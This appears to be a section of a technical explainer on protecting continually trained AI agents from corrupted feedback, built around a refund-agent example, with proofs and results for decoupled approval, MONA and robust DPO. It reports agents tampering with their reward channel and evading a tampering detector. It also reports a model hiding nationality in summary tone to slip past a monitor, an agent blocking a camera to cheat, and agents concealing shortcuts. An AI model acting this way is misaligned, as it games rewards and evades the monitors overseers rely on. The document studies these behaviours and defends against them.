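| Fault | Measure that can reveal it | Delay | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gets worse at known kinds of case | Old and new versions compared on a reference set | None, if the test comes before release | Kinds of case missing from the set |
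| A common behaviour slowly becomes more frequent | CUSUM on the fixed-mix rate | About 8 weeks for a 2-point rise | Refunds that go to the wrong people while the rate stays level |
| Reviewers stop checking | Seeded test cases | 9 working days for a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 50% | Types of error that nobody plants |
| Reviewers favour well-written mistakes | Gap between approval and audited quality | Until the next audit | Mistakes that the auditors also make |
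| The agent wrongly withholds an action | Audit of cases where it did nothing, or a random trial | Until the audit or investigations finish | People who have stopped applying |
| A few accounts give false ratings | Account concentration and timing, for each kind of case | Hours to weeks | Slow attacks from many accounts |
| False labels teach a particular behaviour | Influence scores or reward-model features, followed by an audit | Usually after someone notices the behaviour | Behaviours without suitable trusted examples; unreliable for reinforcement learning |
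| Memory contains a bad lesson | The same model tested with and without its memory | Until the next test | Lessons that the software retrieves only in rare cases |
| The agent conceals shortcuts | Independent checks of its actions and results | Until the check runs | Shortcuts that also fool the check |

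## Training methods and safeguards that limit bad feedback

No training method can recover the intended objective if there is no limit on how its feedback can be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proved this with a model in which every situation has a true reward, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. The agent doesn't know the true rewards or the function.

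The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a true reward of $r$ becomes $1-r$ in the mirror world, and the corruption function changes so that the agent's observations stay the same. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and over $t$ steps its true rewards in the two worlds add up to $t$.

Regret is the true reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for its world. If $\text{Reg}(\pi)$ is the regret of policy $\pi$ in the world that suits it least, then for every policy

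$$\text{Reg}(\pi) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\pi'} \text{Reg}(\pi')$$

Even the best learning method can therefore at most halve the worst possible regret. In the refund company's mirror world, reviewers approve exactly the refunds that customers aren't owed. The approval records can't rule out this absurd case. The company rules it out by assuming or checking that reviewers reject bad refunds more often than good ones.

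Everitt and colleagues avoided the result by assuming that some situations give reliable feedback and that at most $q$ of the others are corrupt. This isn't enough for ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent observes a situation's reward only while it is in that situation, so it can't check a falsely high reward against observations from elsewhere. They constructed cases in which the agent does almost as badly as possible in the long run, even if it knows that some rewards may be false. But the agent can learn the true rewards if it can observe each one from a reliable situation, or from more than $2q$ situations, because most of those must be right.

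The refund company could use the courier's investigation as a reliable source of feedback. Without it, the company could have five reviewers judge each refund and accept the majority verdict, at five times the cost. This works if at most two reviewers give false verdicts and the other three always judge correctly, but it fails if most of them have stopped reading the cases.

### Decoupled approval

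An agent can also corrupt its own feedback. Suppose customers rate the refund agent's replies, and a customer who has just received a voucher rates any reply 0.3 higher. The agent then gets extra reward for giving vouchers, whether or not they were the right response.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, remove this incentive by separating the action the agent takes from the action someone judges. In situation $s$, the software draws two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out $a$, while the reviewer says how good $k$ would have been. Training then changes only the probability of $k$:

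$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s), \qquad \tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\delta(s,k)$ is the honest approval of $k$, and $c_{s'}$ is the distortion in the new situation $s'$ that $a$ brought about. The distortion is the same whichever $k$ the reviewer judges. Since the software drew $a$ and $k$ independently, the average update splits in two:

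$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\bigr]$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the last factor is zero and only the honest approval remains. Uniform approval gives no direction for the same reason.

Suppose customers would honestly rate a voucher at 0.5 and a check of the tracking record at 0.6, but receiving a voucher raises any rating they give by 0.3. The agent does each half the time. In ordinary training, the voucher scores 0.8 and the check 0.6, so training favors the voucher. Under decoupled approval, half the ratings of each option come after a voucher, so both rise by 0.15 on average. The check then scores 0.75 and the voucher 0.65, the same margin as with honest ratings.

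Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks recorded its feedback, and the agent could push or carry the blocks. An episode counted as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
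| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval feedback, which rates each action on its long-term merit and so gives the agent no reason to set up future tampering. Decoupling then lowered the tampering rate to that of an agent with nothing to gain from tampering, so the remaining cases may be accidents. The detector caught every tampering episode by an agent that hadn't trained against it, but the agent that had learned to tamper undetected in 46% of episodes.

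The approval in this experiment came from a network that had learned from the true rewards, so it was far better than a tired reviewer's. Decoupling doesn't help when a reviewer approves bad proposals, because someone who catches few bad actions will miss just as many when the agent doesn't carry them out. The proof also doesn't cover a distortion that depends on $k$. If fluent writing discourages checking, the extra approval goes to the fluent proposals themselves and doesn't cancel out. Uesato and colleagues call actions that raise their own ratings "self-aggrandizing" and acknowledge that their proof excludes them.

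Reviewers may also find it harder to judge an action that never happened. The refund company already has part of the protection because its reviewers decide before any money moves. A payment therefore can't influence its own approval, though the wording of the proposal can still sway reviewers.

### Approving each step without rewarding what follows

Some bad strategies take several steps, each harmless on its own. For example, the refund agent might summarise a complaint and then propose a refund. Ordinary training also rewards the summary when the refund is later approved, so the agent could learn to omit the tracking record from its summaries.

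Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) credits each step only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only from steps whose value the overseer can see in advance.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided each loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries and scored higher than was possible without using it. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, the English applicant got a more negative summary than the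 Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality had almost no effect on the decisions, and the model scored about as high as was possible without using nationality.

The protection depends on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used the result as approval for the summary, the hidden nationality signals returned. Approval therefore has to reflect whether a step looks sensible to the overseer, not whether it led to a high score. An accurate investigation of a paid refund is still the best evidence about that refund, but if the outcome measure is flawed, an agent rewarded for the outcomes of its earlier steps can learn to exploit the flaw.

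MONA can't fix an individual bad step that looks good, such as a confident proposal for a refund the customer isn't owed. It also prevents an agent from learning good strategies that its overseers don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaces perfect approval with a learned model of it in a small grid game where the agent can cheat by blocking a camera to score twice. In the game's published results, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary training. Under MONA with perfect approval, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. With Heath's best learned approval, the agent also never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the agent may not have learned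 enough to cheat.

### Correcting for random mistakes

If labels are wrong at random and the company knows how often, it can correct for the errors. Let $p$ be the probability that a careful rater prefers reply A to reply B, and $\varepsilon$ the chance that a label gets reversed. The share of labels favouring A is then

$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p$$

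With $p$ at 80% and $\varepsilon$ at 10%, 74% of the labels favour A. Solving for $p$ gives $(0.74-0.10)/0.80$, or 80% again.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, build this correction into preference tuning. If $\ell$ is the usual DPO loss for the label as recorded and $\ell'$ is the loss for the opposite label, their method minimises

$$\hat\ell = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell - \varepsilon\,\ell'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

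To see why this works, call the losses for the true label and its opposite $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$. The recorded label is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so the average of the numerator is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\bigl[(1-\varepsilon)\ell_A - \varepsilon\ell_B\bigr] + \varepsilon\bigl[(1-\varepsilon)\ell_B - \varepsilon\ell_A\bigr] = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell_A$$

Dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ leaves the loss for the true label.

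The correction removes the bias but makes the data noisier. For log-linear models with $d$ weights and $n$ comparisons, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the weights is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Keeping this bound fixed requires $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons, which is 1.6 times as many at 10% reversed labels, 6.25 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. A bound on the weights doesn't directly limit how much reward the policy loses. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) gives a bound on that loss that shrinks at the much slower rate of $1/n^{1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

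In practice, the correction recovers part of the loss. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, reversed 30% of labels at random and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Another model compared its answers with those of a version trained on the original labels, so a win rate of 50% would mean the reversals did no harm. Plain DPO won 34.5% of comparisons, and DPO corrected with the exact error rate won 40.0%.

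### When mistakes follow a pattern

A single error rate can't describe reviewers who make most of their mistakes on one kind of case. Suppose careful raters would prefer the better reply 80% of the time. In a tenth of the pairs, the worse reply is more fluent, and 70% of those labels get reversed. All the other labels are right, so the overall error rate is 7%. In the fluent pairs, the share of labels favouring the better reply is

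$$0.70 + (1-1.4)\times 0.80 = 0.38$$

Correcting with the overall error rate gives $(0.38-0.07)/0.86 = 0.36$, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 0.38. The formula leaves 50% unchanged and pushes every other figure away from it, so it can't restore a preference that the errors have reversed. It fails in the same way against coordinated attacks. When 100 false verdicts out of 10,000 all concern one courier, correcting for a 1% error rate changes that courier's factor from −0.33 to −0.34.

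In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each pair of replies is labeled wrongly, using features such as the replies' length. If this probability exceeds 50%, the method can train against the recorded label. To test it, they reversed labels according to such features and trained a one-billion-parameter model. The table shows how often each version identified the preferred reply in clean test pairs.

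| Labels reversed | Plain DPO | One error rate for all pairs | An error rate for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

At 40%, the single-rate correction did worse than no correction. The difference was smaller in the answers the models wrote, where the per-pair method beat the untuned model 69.8% of the time, compared with 64.4% for plain DPO. The test also favoured the per-pair method, because a formula of the same type as the method's had produced the errors. The length of a proposal won't reveal whether a corrupt reviewer is lying about one courier's parcels.

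Luo and colleagues don't need to know what the errors depend on. Their method gives each comparison a reliability weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and models the chance of the recorded label as

$$w\,p^{+} + (1-w)(1-p^{+})$$

where $p^{+}$ is the model's own probability that the label is right. Comparisons the model agrees with keep a weight of 1, and those it strongly contradicts lose weight or even count in reverse. With 30% of labels reversed at random, the resulting model won 55.1% of comparisons against the version trained on the original labels. It also won 52.8% with no added errors, so part of the gain had nothing to do with repairing them. The method flagged only about 30% of the reversed labels, along with 11–13% of the correct ones.

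If people prefer A to B 90% of the time, a single vote for B could be an error or an honest minority view. Luo and colleagues prove that when errors and correct labels are equally likely beforehand, even someone who knows the true 90% rate will misclassify such labels 10% of the time.

In a simulation where label errors depended on a feature, the error in the direction of the learned preference was 0.592 with the single-rate correction and 0.591 with plain DPO. Luo and colleagues' method reduced it only to 0.566, compared with 0.153 for training on correct labels.

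This method starts from the model's existing judgement, which is risky if the agent has already drifted. If the refund agent has learned to favour bad refunds, the labels it contradicts most strongly will include rejections from its few careful reviewers, and the method would discount those rejections. A company should therefore calculate the weights with a model that performs well on a reference set, not with the learning agent.

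### Limits on a deliberate attack

An attacker can choose which labels to falsify, so some methods guarantee a result for any choice of false labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* assumes that at most $K$ of $N$ labels are false, without trying to identify which ones. In a log-linear model, reversing a label changes the update by a fixed amount, so a company can calculate each pair's impact before training and remove the $K$ pairs with the greatest impact.

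If $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th largest impact, the average update differs from that of plain DPO on clean data by at most

$$\frac{K s_{(K+1)} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}}{N} + \frac{K s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}$$

The left-hand fraction accounts for the error from discarding data, and the right-hand one bounds the effect of the false labels that remain. If every pair has the same impact $s$, the bound is about $0.03s$ when 1% of labels are false. At 30% it is $1.03s$, which is larger than any update that clean data could produce, so the guarantee is of little use.

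The method worked best against the attack it was designed to counter. When 30% of 160,000 labels were reversed, all on high-impact pairs, removal reduced the learned policy's distance to the clean policy from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attack designed to produce a chosen policy, the method's learned policy was 9.3% closer to the clean policy than that of a matched method without removal, when both included a penalty for moving away from the starting model. These tests used small models built on text features, not full language models.

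The company also has to guess $K$. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the company loses useful data. At the refund company, the pairs with the greatest impact could well include the rare cases that teach the agent to consult a specialist.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps all the pairs and trains against the worst plausible version of the preferences. *SquareχPO* (2025) covers Huber corruption, in which a limited share of labels may come from any source. This is a harder problem than labels reversed at random. Guarantees like these generally concern average performance, so a company would still have to test the agent on the kind of case an attacker might choose.

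### Unread approvals as missing data

An approval given after just two seconds, in bulk, or by an "always allow" rule shows only that nobody objected. The simplest remedy for this rubber-stamping is for the company to store such approvals as "unchecked" and leave them out of training.

If a careful reviewer reads only one proposal in eight, keeping only the records of proposals they read would raise the gap between the approval rates of good and bad proposals from 0.109 to 0.87, but would leave only 1,250 of every 10,000 records.

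Leaving records out of training can also create a new incentive. When Cursor discarded examples with broken tool calls, Composer learned to make a broken call when it expected to fail. Similarly, when the refund agent expects a rejection, it could learn to write proposals that nobody reads. To prevent this, the software can choose at random which proposals need a full check, whatever their wording, and ask the reviewer to enter the delivery date from the tracking record. This takes reviewers' time, and the company learns nothing from the proposals that aren't checked.

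### Weighting by catch rate

If reviewers do read proposals but miss many faults, the company can use the catch rate measured with seeded test cases to correct the reward. With $A$ as 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, the corrected reward is

$$\hat r = \frac{A-(1-h)}{h-f}$$

The reward averages 1 for good proposals and 0 for bad ones. If a reviewer rejects 13.6% of bad proposals ($h$) and 3% of good ones ($f$), an approval gives a reward of about 1.3 and a rejection about −8.2.

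With one reviewer and no other rewards, this only rescales the numbers and doesn't change which action scores highest. The rescaling matters when the company combines reviewers or adds a speed bonus. A bad refund would then outscore a good one only if the bonus exceeded 1, instead of 0.106. But if the catch rate has since fallen to 5% without anyone noticing, a bonus above 0.19 is enough.

The correction also magnifies random error. For the same precision, the company needs about 67 to 88 times as many verdicts from this reviewer as from one who catches 90%. *RE-PO* (2025) gives each annotator a reliability parameter, the probability that their label matches the noise-free preference. A single figure per person still doesn't reveal when someone is honest about every courier except one.

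### Caps and delays against false ratings

Limiting each account's influence protects against a determined individual. Suppose one account gives 100 false verdicts on a courier's parcels and fifty honest accounts give one each. If the company counts at most five verdicts per account for each courier, only 5 of the remaining 55 are false, and the factor rises from −0.33 to 0.82. An attacker with 20 accounts can bring it back to −0.33, so the cap works only if accounts are hard to create. If the account with 100 verdicts belongs to an honest specialist, the cap discards 95 of the company's best verdicts.

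Delaying an update gives audits and investigations time to finish. If the courier takes three weeks to investigate, a three-week delay lets the company replace many approvals with findings. But during that time, the agent keeps repeating mistakes that new feedback could have fixed.

The delay also makes the records out of date. An older version of the policy chose the actions, but the policy-gradient formula assumes that the current one did. A company can correct for this by multiplying each record's update by the action's current probability divided by its probability at the time. If an action's probability has risen from 1% to 20%, each old record of it counts 20 times, including any false approvals. Methods that rely on very fresh data, such as Cursor's, would lose much of their advantage.

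Smaller updates also slow the damage. In the earlier example with a speed bonus, bad proposals grew from 1% to 17% at a training strength of 100. At half that strength, they would reach 4.3%, but the agent would learn less from good feedback too.

### Sources for memories and a way back

Bad lessons in memory are easier to remove if the software stores a list of the tasks, verdicts and accounts each one came from. When the company finds a false approval, it can look up every lesson based on it, including rules that the software derived from other rules. If one of a rule's 20 records is false, the software can rewrite the rule from the other 19. The lists take up storage and may contain customers' personal data that the company might otherwise have deleted. The software must also record each source when it creates the lesson, since nobody can reliably reconstruct the list later.

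Rolling back is the remedy when the company can't tell what went wrong. OpenAI returned GPT-4o to its previous version in about a day. But if false feedback entered in week 3 and the company finds it in week 11, restoring the whole week-2 version, including its memory, discards nine weeks of learning. The company also has to remove the false records before retraining, or the agent will learn from them again in the next update. The company can then train on the records it still trusts, although those from later weeks describe complaints handled by the policy it just removed.

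### What the EU AI Act requires

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a system classed as high-risk must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for anomalies, and override or stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and to address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

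Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or requires seeded test cases. Mitchell and colleagues point out that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they can realistically do it at each decision. Awareness alone may not be enough, since some people in the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues followed recommendations they had rated as poor.

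Hiring systems count as high-risk uses, but an agent that proposes refunds for late parcels probably would not. The requirements were due to apply to hiring and similar uses from August 2, 2026. Amendments agreed in 2026 moved that date to December 2, 2027, and set August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.
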